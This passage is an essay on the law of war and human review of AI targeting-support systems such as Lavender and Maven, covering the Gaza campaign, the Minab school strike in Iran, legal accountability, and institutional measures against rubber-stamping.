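No treaty sets a minimum time for a human to consider a target before approving it. The laws of war require an attacker to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians. An officer can therefore lawfully approve a strike on a launcher in ten seconds, while a board can spend an hour reviewing a strike on a house and still approve it unlawfully. The legal dispute over rubber-stamping is mostly about whether a check still counts as feasible when the attacker's own timetable left no time for it.

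### The rules and the states they bind

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the relevant rules most fully. Its rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, article 50 requires the attacker to presume that the person is. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that civilians normally use, and gives houses and schools as examples.

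The precautions in Article 57 apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes planners as well as the commander who signs. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and to keep civilian harm low. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" they anticipate. If it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, they must cancel or suspend the attack. When several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. The commander choosing among three relay stations therefore has to pick the one where his staff expect no deaths.

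The treaty binds none of the three governments in these wars. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Customary law binds all three, meaning the rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) lists the customary duties that apply to the war there, including verifying targets, cancelling or suspending mistaken attacks, and respecting proportionality. The presumption of civilian status was more controversial. The Pentagon long denied that it was customary, but since 2023 it has instructed commanders in its law-of-war manual to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

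Iran has duties as a defender too, including keeping military sites away from civilians where feasible. It may have breached that duty by allowing a school beside a naval base. Even if it did, the attacker was still obliged to verify its targets.

All of these duties concern conduct rather than results. A commander who makes every feasible check has met the duty to verify, even if the warehouse he hits turns out to hold only flour. Skipping an easy check breaches that duty even when the warehouse is full of rockets, though nobody is likely to investigate in that case.

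### Does a self-imposed rush excuse a missing check?

The main legal argument against approving targets in bulk runs as follows.

1. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify each target.
2. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available.
3. A shortage of time that the attacker created by choosing the pace does not excuse a missing check.
4. Many of the targets approved in a hurry could have waited.

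It follows that approving those targets without the check was unlawful.

Few lawyers dispute the duty to verify targets, but article 57 doesn't specify who must do it. In his Opinio Juris commentary on Lavender, Christopher Elliott estimated from Israeli announcements that the army struck about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours of its air campaign. He guessed that about ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time, and found it implausible that they could have reviewed so many targets diligently. By these figures, each target could have received almost 17 minutes of a lawyer's time, which is far more than 20 seconds but still short for deciding whether a family home is a lawful target.

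Cox, a former American military lawyer, replied that the law doesn't require a lawyer to review every target. He said he had taken part in thousands of these reviews and that his concerns had several times prevented a strike that would have killed civilians, but he regards reviewing every file as good practice rather than a duty. He is right about the treaty, which only requires that legal advisers be available to commanders. A missing lawyer or a quick signature is therefore not a breach in itself, but it becomes serious if nobody else verified the target either.

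Lawyers also widely agree that feasibility depends on circumstances. A 1980 treaty on incendiary weapons, which the United States has joined, defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable given all the circumstances at the time, including "humanitarian and military considerations". In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied the duty to NATO's bombing in Kosovo. It said the duty was high but not absolute, and it left commanders some discretion over how to use their resources. It also said that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures don't necessarily show that they are inadequate.

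An American commander could rely on that passage, since his forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran. But nobody has published how many of those strikes were mistaken. The same committee also said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and use their available technical means to identify targets. A good overall record wouldn't excuse a commander who ignored a warning about a particular building.

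The most contested claim is that self-imposed haste does not excuse an attacker from taking precautions. In its favour, the duty to take them would mean very little if an attacker could escape it by ordering a faster schedule. A general could skip a day of surveillance by scheduling the strike for that evening. Article 57 also applies to planners, so they are already bound by the duty when they choose the pace.

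A commander can reply that the definition of feasibility includes military considerations, and that speed is a legitimate one. Hitting many sites at once can stop the enemy from dispersing its forces and may shorten the war. No treaty distinguishes between a shortage of time that the enemy imposed and one that the attacker chose. On this view, a court should take the value of surprise into account when it judges the operation.

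This reply defeats the claim as stated, because self-imposed haste can sometimes justify skipping a check. It doesn't defeat the narrower claim that the attacker has to show that speed was worth skipping the check for the target in question, not only for the campaign as a whole. Suppose a force plans to strike 1,000 sites on the first night, and 50 of them have records more than five years old. If getting and reading a new satellite image takes half an hour per site, two analysts can finish all 50 in about 13 hours. Looking at an image doesn't alert the enemy, so the commander can't cite surprise as a reason to skip it. His argument would be much stronger if the image left doubt and the site needed a week of observation by drone, which the enemy might notice.

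Commanders also say that courts must judge them on what they reasonably knew, not on what investigators found later. That is the accepted standard, but it includes information that was reasonably available to them, even if they didn't read it.

Whether a strike could have waited depends on the target. Elliott points out that Israel had no troops in Gaza on 8 October, so the main threat to its forces was rocket fire. He doubts that all the places struck were active launch sites. A strike on a launcher being reloaded couldn't wait, but one on a junior militant's home usually could. This doesn't rule out group approvals where one check covers the whole group, but it is a strong argument against approving strikes on fixed sites and family homes when someone skipped an available check to save time.

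*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), by Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, follows this software through the whole planning process. Dorsey and Bo warn that its speed and scale can weaken the human judgment that legal compliance depends on. Their approach fits the wording of article 57, because a planner who sets the threshold for a target list or the date of an attack may determine, long before anyone clicks "approve", whether verification is possible.

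### Applying the rules to Gaza

Many lawyers accept that a member of an armed group whose continuous role is to fight is a lawful target even at home. The army's decision to include junior militants was therefore not unlawful merely because of their rank. But the army still had to verify that each man was a militant and that the expected harm to his family and neighbours wasn't excessive.

If B.'s account is accurate, checking for a male voice fell far short of everything feasible. The army had used fuller methods before the war and could have used them on fewer men at a time. The reported accuracy of 90 percent doesn't make the check sufficient, because the treaty applies the presumption of civilian status to each person rather than to the list as a whole. The law sets no percentage at which doubt disappears, and officers in combat must often act without certainty. But a commander who knows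 that one name in ten is wrong, and can examine the names further, has a reason to do so before killing anyone on the list.

Preset limits on civilian deaths create a separate problem if officers treat them as permission. A limit of 15 deaths can restrain officers who still weigh each strike below it. Otherwise, nobody has compared the deaths with the advantage, possibly very small, of killing that particular militant. The legal case against the army would be much weaker if it assessed each strike individually in practice, as it says its procedures require.

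The UN human rights office examined six other attacks in Gaza between October and December 2023, in which it confirmed 218 deaths. Global Issues' *Laws of war likely 'consistently violated' in Israeli strikes on Gaza* (2024) reports that the office concluded Israel appeared to have consistently violated the requirement to choose means and methods of warfare that minimise civilian harm. The finding concerns the suspected use of heavy bombs in places such as refugee camps and a market. It supports a broader claim that the army took too few precautions, but it doesn't show how officers verified the names on Lavender's list.

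### What the UN mission found about Minab

Lawyers criticised the Minab strike within weeks. Human Rights Watch said in March that the preliminary American findings showed a violation that was more than "a blameless mistake". Bo similarly wrote in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence and failing to verify the target were serious breaches of the duty to take precautions.

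Bo also argued that if planners had fed old data into an AI system, failing to set up the system correctly would itself be a breach, because such systems can flag old data and prompt another check. Palantir reportedly added a feature for finding inconsistencies only after the strike, which weakens this argument but not her broader conclusion about the failure to verify.

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its report on 17 September 2026. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) quotes the report's main conclusion, from paragraph 126. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. It noted that the United States had not answered its requests for information or fully disclosed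 the results of its own investigation.

The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that, in the mission's view, the failure to update the records and confirm that the building was military "went beyond mere negligence". The mission said the United States had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran* reports that the mission also cited public statements by President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth as signs that they gave civilian protection and the laws of war a low priority. Hegseth had said the United States would dispense with "stupid rules of engagement".

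The American government rejected the report. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* quotes White House spokesperson Anna Kelly, who said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said that it gave the findings no credibility and that the administration had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council, which created the mission. The Pentagon wouldn't comment on an outside report and said its own investigation was continuing. Those statements dispute the Council's legitimacy but don't address the evidence about the school. Trump had said in June that nobody purposefully attacked it. Even if that is true, the United States could still have been reckless, as the mission alleged.

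The mission's finding rests on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction, and a fact-finding mission can't bring charges. The mission also had to judge the attacker's decision without the attacker's files. The chapter *Human Rights Council's Fact-Finding Missions and the Assessment of Violations* examines whether such missions can infer a breach of article 57 at all, since compliance depends on information that the attacker had beforehand. At Minab, some of that information was public. The mission pointed to murals, signs and playgrounds, and to satellite images that reportedly showed children in the courtyard. From this evidence, it is easier to infer that a check was feasible than to infer what a particular commander knew.

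### Was it an indiscriminate attack or a mistake?

The breach of the duty to verify is well supported, but the war-crime finding is more open to dispute. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026), a commentary in Opinio Juris, calls the mission's analysis unconvincing and says the mission could have said more to make its case, though Rona has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes in Iran.

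The word "indiscriminate" is hard to apply to the Minab strike. The mission also used it for a strike that day on a sports centre in Lamerd, which the US denies carrying out, because it considered the weapon too imprecise for a populated area. At Minab, the mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. The planners apparently aimed precisely at what they believed was a military building, which looks like the opposite of an indiscriminate attack. The mission's supporters can answer that an attack must be directed at a specific military objective, and that people who haven't established what a building is have aimed only at a location. That answer is plausible for a site about which the planners had serious doubts, but applying it to every mistaken identification would make all such mistakes indiscriminate attacks.

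The other difficulty is the attackers' intent. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that the mission found intent to strike a civilian target. But the passages it quotes show only that the United States meant to hit that building, not that it knew the building was a school. The mission's charge was different for Israel's 2025 strike on Evin prison in Tehran, where it found reasonable grounds to believe that Israel had intentionally attacked a civilian object, Daily Maverick reported.

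Amnesty International said that failing to identify the school at Minab would indicate gross negligence by the attackers and a serious violation of the law. It said that attacking would be reckless if they knew about the school and took no precautions, such as waiting until night. The mission's finding lies between the two, because it describes attackers who may not have known the building was a school but were aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian.

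An outdated database doesn't prove such awareness, since someone can forget to update a record without thinking about the risk. Hegseth's remarks show a general attitude but not what anyone knew about this site. The warnings that CNN's sources described would be much better evidence. If a commander saw an alert that the site's information was old and approved the strike anyway, a prosecutor could argue that he consciously took the risk. The commander could answer that the alert mentioned old data and not a school, and that he had no particular reason to expect civilians there.

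### Many hands and one database

A crime normally requires the same person to commit the forbidden act and have the guilty state of mind. At Minab, these may have been split among several people. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 didn't choose the target. The planners who listed the site may have known only the old entry. Commanders may have known that the data was old but not what had changed. The crew that launched the missiles probably had little more than coordinates. Together they had enough information to prevent the strike, but a prosecutor can't attribute their combined knowledge to any one of them.

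Charging a senior officer with failing to control his subordinates doesn't easily solve this, because that form of liability usually requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. The Kosovo committee faced the same difficulty over the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It thought the aircrew bore no responsibility for having been given the wrong target, and that it was inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when officials of another agency had supplied the wrong information.

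Bo points out that failing to take precautions isn't itself a war crime, but that gross failures to verify can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. How much that evidence proves depends partly on the court. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) explains that some lawyers trained in continental European legal traditions read "intentionally" to include recklessness, while lawyers from English-speaking systems are less likely to. UN investigators in Syria took the wider view, writing that an indiscriminate attack that kills or injures civilians is a war crime if the attackers act recklessly, according to The Moscow Times' *UN investigators link US, Syrian and Russian forces to war crimes*. Judges at the International Criminal Court have read the court's general rule on intent more narrowly, and the United States, Syria and Russia haven't joined that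 court.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different danger: blame can fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can do the same for an automated system, absorbing blame that would otherwise damage trust in the system and its makers. She discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, public attention focused on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the automation had limited what the operators could understand or do.

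The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand in 2003 fits Elish's description well, because the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. B. fits it less well, because he knew he was adding nothing as a check and kept approving strikes. Still, his superiors had set the error rate and the 20-second routine, so it would be unfair to blame him alone for the men whom Lavender wrongly marked. Elish's idea is a reason to examine responsibility further up the chain of command, but it does not excuse everyone at the bottom.

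It also doesn't protect a senior commander who saw a warning and had the power to wait, since he had the control that Elish's operators lacked. At Minab, most of the blame has so far fallen on a database, which nobody can prosecute. But a state is responsible for what its armed forces do as a whole, and Human Rights Watch notes that a government that violates the laws of war owes full reparation. The United States could therefore pay the families of Minab without proving which of its officers should have stopped the strike, though it would first have to accept responsibility.

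## What must an institution provide so that reviewers can refuse a target?

The law requires an attacker to make feasible checks but leaves each armed force to organise them. Even a conscientious officer can do little if she has 20 seconds per target, one old entry in the target's file and a commander who overrules every objection. An army can change all of these conditions, often cheaply, but the changes tend to fail when a war starts and headquarters is in a hurry.

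### Matching reviewers to nominations

An army can tie the number of reviewers to the number of nominations. If a nomination needs half an hour on average and reviewers work 12 hours a day, 1,000 nominations a day require 42 reviewers and 5,000 require 209. If the army can't find that many reviewers, it can instead cap nominations at the number its reviewers can handle, which for 20 reviewers is 480 a day.

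Staffing rules work more slowly than a cap on targets, which takes effect the day it is imposed. The Pentagon's inspector general, DoD OIG (2026), found that more than a dozen parts of the department had trouble hiring and training qualified people for its civilian-harm programme, even with three years to do it. If a headquarters' software began to propose five times as many targets, the headquarters couldn't recruit 167 more reviewers that week.

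The cap should be set in hours of review, because some targets take much longer to review than others. Under a cap of 480 targets, staff could send 480 family homes to reviewers who, by the earlier estimate, have time to review only 60.

A commander will want to lift the cap on targets on the opening night, when nominations peak. Someone outside the unit that wants the strikes should decide whether to raise it, and should have to name the check that the force will drop. Staff may also evade the cap by listing a compound of nine buildings as one target. The case for caps still rests only on arithmetic. To test a cap, a force would have to compare how often reviewers catch errors with and without it.

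### Judging before seeing the advice

Software can hide its recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own judgment. Kahn and colleagues used this order for everyone in their aircraft experiment, so their results don't show how much it helped. The luggage-screening experiments come closer to showing this, since having less time did no harm when the advice came after the inspection.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three interface designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One design required a decision before showing the program's suggestion, another made people wait for the suggestion, and the third showed it only on request. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when the program simply explained its advice. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped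 most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy hard thinking. If an army lets its officers choose the interface they like, they may therefore pick the one that does least to stop them from following wrong suggestions.

Hiding the advice is harder in targeting, because reviewers know that someone already suspects any building in the queue. Staff could mix in similar buildings that nobody has nominated, without labelling which are which. If these made up a third of the queue, reviewers would have 50% more buildings to review.

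A hurried reviewer can also defeat the design by typing "unclear" and moving on to the recommendation. Answers about what she saw, such as how many men were unloading the truck and what they carried, are harder to fake. A reviewer who has written down an opinion may still defend it when the machine is right, so a force would have to check whether reviewers reject more good nominations as well as whether they approve fewer bad ones.

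### Open folders and expired records

Reviewers need to see the evidence for a target to judge it independently. A useful folder lists each piece of evidence separately, with its origin and date, and lets the reviewer open it. It also includes results from a search of the other databases, since the note about the school at Minab was in a separate tool, according to Straight Arrow News.

A reviewer may be unable to check the intelligence behind a target because she lacks the security clearance, because the folder holds 200 documents and she has ten minutes, or because commands use the same words differently. The US Defense Department's inspector general found that the Joint Staff hadn't standardised how confident officers must be in the intelligence before they make a positive identification. Two commands can therefore both write "positive identification" and mean different levels of certainty.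 The Joint Staff replied that the Pentagon's plan had asked it only for common terms, which it supplied. Even if that is right, a reviewer still can't tell what the phrase means in a folder from another command.

Minab also shows why a warning is weaker than a block, since by CNN's account commanders could bypass the alerts about old records. An expiry date would have disabled approval until someone had looked again. Records should expire sooner when the facts in them can change faster. A runway's position might stay valid for years, the use of a building in a town for a few months, and a list of the people inside a house for an hour.

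Analysts preparing for the Iran war reportedly updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed ones largely unverified, according to Aydogan (2026), who summarises CNN's report for the Turkish agency Anadolu. That order makes sense if the worry is that a target has moved, but it misses a fixed building that has become a school.

Users can easily get around an expiry date by typing in today's date, so the system should accept a renewal only with a new observation attached and the name of the person who examined it. Commanders also need an override for emergencies, but if they can use it on 1,000 records with one click, the block is no stronger than a warning. An officer from outside the planning staff should therefore have to give a reason for each target.

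### Arguing against the target

For the flour warehouse, a red team would write down the best innocent explanation of the trucks. It would then name an observation that could distinguish flour from rockets, such as a clear picture of men unloading, so that reviewers could test the explanation rather than only debate it.

The Pentagon began building this capacity after the Kabul strike. According to DoD OIG, the Army reopened a red-team school, which held its first course in autumn 2023, and the Joint Special Operations Command required training on cognitive bias before deployment. The Army later stopped paying for the school's instructors. The Joint Staff told the inspector general that it had started exploring training with the University at Albany instead.

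The Kabul strike is only one case, so it can't show how often red teams catch errors. Red teams also become less effective in predictable ways. A team that objects to everything soon gets ignored, and one whose members depend on the commander for promotion learns which objections are welcome. There will never be enough people to argue against every target, so the team should challenge the riskiest ones and a random sample of the rest.

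Lawyers and civilian-harm advisers can play a similar part if their objections hold the strike or send it to a higher commander. An adviser has no real say if the chairman can note her objection and carry on, as in the example of the warehouse board. ProPublica reports that critics of the American programme argued extra oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders who need to adapt quickly. That worry is fair when the target is a launcher about to fire, but it has much less force when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for ten years.

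### The American civilian-harm programme

The United States came closest to putting such advisers into its headquarters, and then removed most of them. In 2022, after the Kabul strike and a New York Times series on civilian deaths, the Pentagon adopted its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions, and assigned about 200 people to the work. Some joined a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon, which trained staff and collected lessons. Others joined the regional commands, and the Daily Herald reports that experts took part in attack planning and in some strike teams. In some cases, they acted as a red team.

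Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, reports that in early 2025 Hegseth asked the senior commanders whether to cut 65 percent of the civilian-protection programme's staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the programme. Nine chose the first option, and two refused all three. Central Command wrote that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". The investigation presents the poll as a unanimous rebuff, but most of the commanders accepted a large cut when every option was a cut. The Army's civilian leadership wanted to close the programme, which the acting Army secretary called redundant.

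The cuts went much further than most commanders had accepted.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | About 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Civilian Protection Center | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's team | 10 (or 16) | 1, with a few posts refilled for the Iran war |

In March 2026, ProPublica put the overall loss at around 90 percent, which fits the later figure of two dozen. The figures for the center come from The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, said the number there had fallen from ten to one, while Defense One reports a full staff of 16 and a stated minimum of nine. They may be counting different things, perhaps posts and the people who filled them. Former officials told ProPublica that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts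 to help with the Iran campaign. In April 2025, the command had told The Intercept (2025) that its team would continue its work.

A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in ProPublica's *Empty Seat* said the department considers civilian protection in all phases of planning and "remains committed" to its responsibilities. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told the Pentagon's inspector general that the department was obeying the law because it had named a responsible official and the center still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The inspector general disagreed because the law also requires that official to oversee a working policy and gives the center specific tasks.

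Former staff told ProPublica that the old programme could have made a difference in Iran. Advisers would have started mapping where civilians lived and updating the no-strike list months earlier. One can estimate that, if planning took four weeks, ten people working 12 hours a day could have spent more than three hours on each of the first day's 1,000 targets. One person working the same hours could have spent about 20 minutes on each, with no time for other work.

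That makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it. The programme was incomplete even before the cuts. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of its 11 objectives and partly completed the other four, and test users found the new database for civilian harm unusable. Even if the advisers had looked at the school and raised an alarm, commanders might have bypassed the alarm, as they reportedly bypassed the alerts. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed center.

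In April 2026 Colby proposed restarting part of the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders who had answered the earlier poll endorsed the idea. His proposal would let regional commands rebuild their teams, but the tasks that Defense One lists from his memo are investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims, all of which come after a strike. The new staff would help reviewers refuse targets only if commanders brought them in while the target list was still open.

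### Protecting people who refuse

Reviewers notice what happens to colleagues who object. A month after taking office, Hegseth fired the military's top lawyers, whom he has described as "roadblocks", according to ProPublica. Wes Bryant, who led civilian-harm assessments at the center, criticised the cuts in newspapers and was then put on leave, with his security clearance at risk. Neither case involved refusing a particular target, but a reviewer could still infer that a refusal would be unwelcome.

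A written promise of no retaliation helps little, because a superior can still punish a reviewer with a dull posting or a lukewarm report. It helps more to have someone other than the superior decide what happens to a refused target. The system can send the nomination to an officer in another chain of command, who must sign personally to revive it. Supervisors can also stop ranking reviewers by how many targets they approve. The force can track what happens to refused targets. If planners resubmit most of them and get them approved within the hour, the reviewers' refusals are not preventing strikes.

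This protection must cover honest mistakes too. If a reviewer delays a strike on a real launcher, soldiers may die, and her superiors will be angry. If they punish her but excuse colleagues who approved a strike on a flour warehouse, other reviewers will learn that wrongly approving a target is safer for them than wrongly delaying one.

### Measuring rubber-stamping

The number of targets reviewers reject, which journalists and legislators often ask about, is of little use on its own for judging how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose two cells each receive 1,000 nominations and refuse 20. The first cell received 20 wrong nominations and caught them all. The second received 200 and let 180 through. Both cells have a refusal rate of 2 percent, but the catch rate is 100 percent in the first and 10 percent in the second.

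A force can measure the catch rate by planting nominations it knows are wrong. Airports do something similar with software that inserts false images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener it was a test. A targeting cell could take real past folders and build one fault into each, such as an expired record, a man who shares a militant's name, or a family missing from the estimate. If reviewers caught 45 of 60 planted faults, their catch rate would be 75 percent, give or take about 11 points. With more cases, the force could also learn which faults reviewers miss and whether they miss more at four in the morning.

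False targets planted to test reviewers must never reach a weapon. A Patriot battery once fired on a friendly aircraft following a false track, so nobody should rely on an operator to remember that a case is fake. The safest method is to run the tests in a copy of the system with no connection to the strike units, though reviewers may then guess that they are being tested. If the force uses the live queue, the software should block the false target and reveal that it was false as soon as the reviewer decides.

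Planted cases can make reviewers look more careful than they normally are. People are more likely to spot a fault when faults are common, so regularly planting faulty nominations keeps reviewers more alert than they would be on a normal shift. That is a good reason to keep planting them, but the force shouldn't assume that reviewers would do as well after it stopped. The test also needs sound nominations, so that nobody can pass by refusing everything.

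Logs can show when a reviewer couldn't have checked a target properly. If she approved a house as a target after eight seconds without opening the image, her decision didn't depend on the image. But logs don't record whether she thought about what she opened, and once supervisors reward long review times, people will leave folders open without reading them. Logs are most useful when compared with results from the planted cases. If the catch rate drops whenever the queue passes 300, for example, the force can set its cap at 300.

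All of this measures the reviewers but doesn't show how many real nominations are wrong. To estimate that, a force must investigate a sample of its strikes afterwards. The Pentagon dropped its civilian-harm database in 2025. According to The Intercept, Cooper said in May 2026 that he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions used in Iran. With so few investigations, the command has little chance of learning how accurate its target list was.

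### Can a second program do the checking?

After the strike on Minab, Palantir built tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target. A source quoted in the Hindustan Times's summary of Bloomberg's report said the tools search for factors that would disqualify a target and for errors "that human review may have missed". Software suits part of this job because it can quickly compare the dates on 1,000 records and check the last as thoroughly as the first.

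The civilian-protection center has also developed an AI assistant, which it says cut the time for civilian assessments by 97 percent in an Army exercise. The Intercept gives no figure for the assistant's accuracy. An analyst will have more time for each target only if the headquarters doesn't use the time saved to assess 33 times as many targets.

The benefit of a second check depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers working alone catch half of 100 wrong nominations, 50 get through. Adding a program that independently catches half would cut that to 25. If the reviewers relax because the program is there and catch only a fifth, 40 get through. That is still an improvement, but the humans are doing much less. If the program uses the same old database as the reviewers and catches only what they would have caught, the number stays at 50.

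A green tick from the second program would be particularly dangerous because it could strengthen the habit of relying on Maven to flag old intelligence, since this time the software does look for such faults. A safer design shows only objections, with the evidence for each, and lists the questions the program didn't examine. The program should also block approval until a person resolves any serious conflict it finds.

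The force must also decide who is responsible for a fault that the second program misses. Palantir has built tools that look for such faults, so its contract should specify what they check and who tests them. The force could use the same planted false folders to measure what the program catches alone, what the reviewers catch alone and what they catch together.

### Which rules cover decision support?

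Most of the diplomatic effort has gone into autonomous weapons, and much of it doesn't reach software like Lavender or Maven.

| Rule or proposal | Binding? | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| The laws of war | Yes | Yes, whatever tools the attacker uses |
| US Directive 3000.09 | On the American military | Mostly no, since it governs weapon systems |
| 2023 Political Declaration | No | Yes, as a military use of AI |
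| Red Cross recommendations | No | Partly |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No rules yet | No, as long as a person approves each strike |

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023. The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected. A planning program that helps the operator select targets is not a weapon, so the directive's testing and approval rules don't clearly apply to it. Even where they do apply, the directive doesn't set a minimum review time or a minimum share of wrong targets that reviewers must catch.

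Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on military AI by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration isn't legally binding, and training wouldn't have changed B.'s orders.

The Red Cross holds that people must judge for themselves whether an attack is lawful. This principle covers decision support, but the organization's most specific demands concern autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

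Governments discussed such a treaty in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

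The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible, but the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

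Even a strong treaty would probably leave out systems like Lavender and Maven, because the talks concern only autonomous weapons (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A May 2025 draft by the experts called for measures to detect and correct automation bias, but only for those weapons. If states tightly restrict autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems, an army could avoid the restrictions by adding a person who clicks "accept".

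Diplomats could close that gap by defining what counts as human approval. The definition might require that the approver can see the evidence, has time to examine it and can stop the attack. Governments that oppose a treaty could reply that the laws of war already require this. They could show they mean it without a treaty by ordering their forces to measure catch rates and publishing the results.
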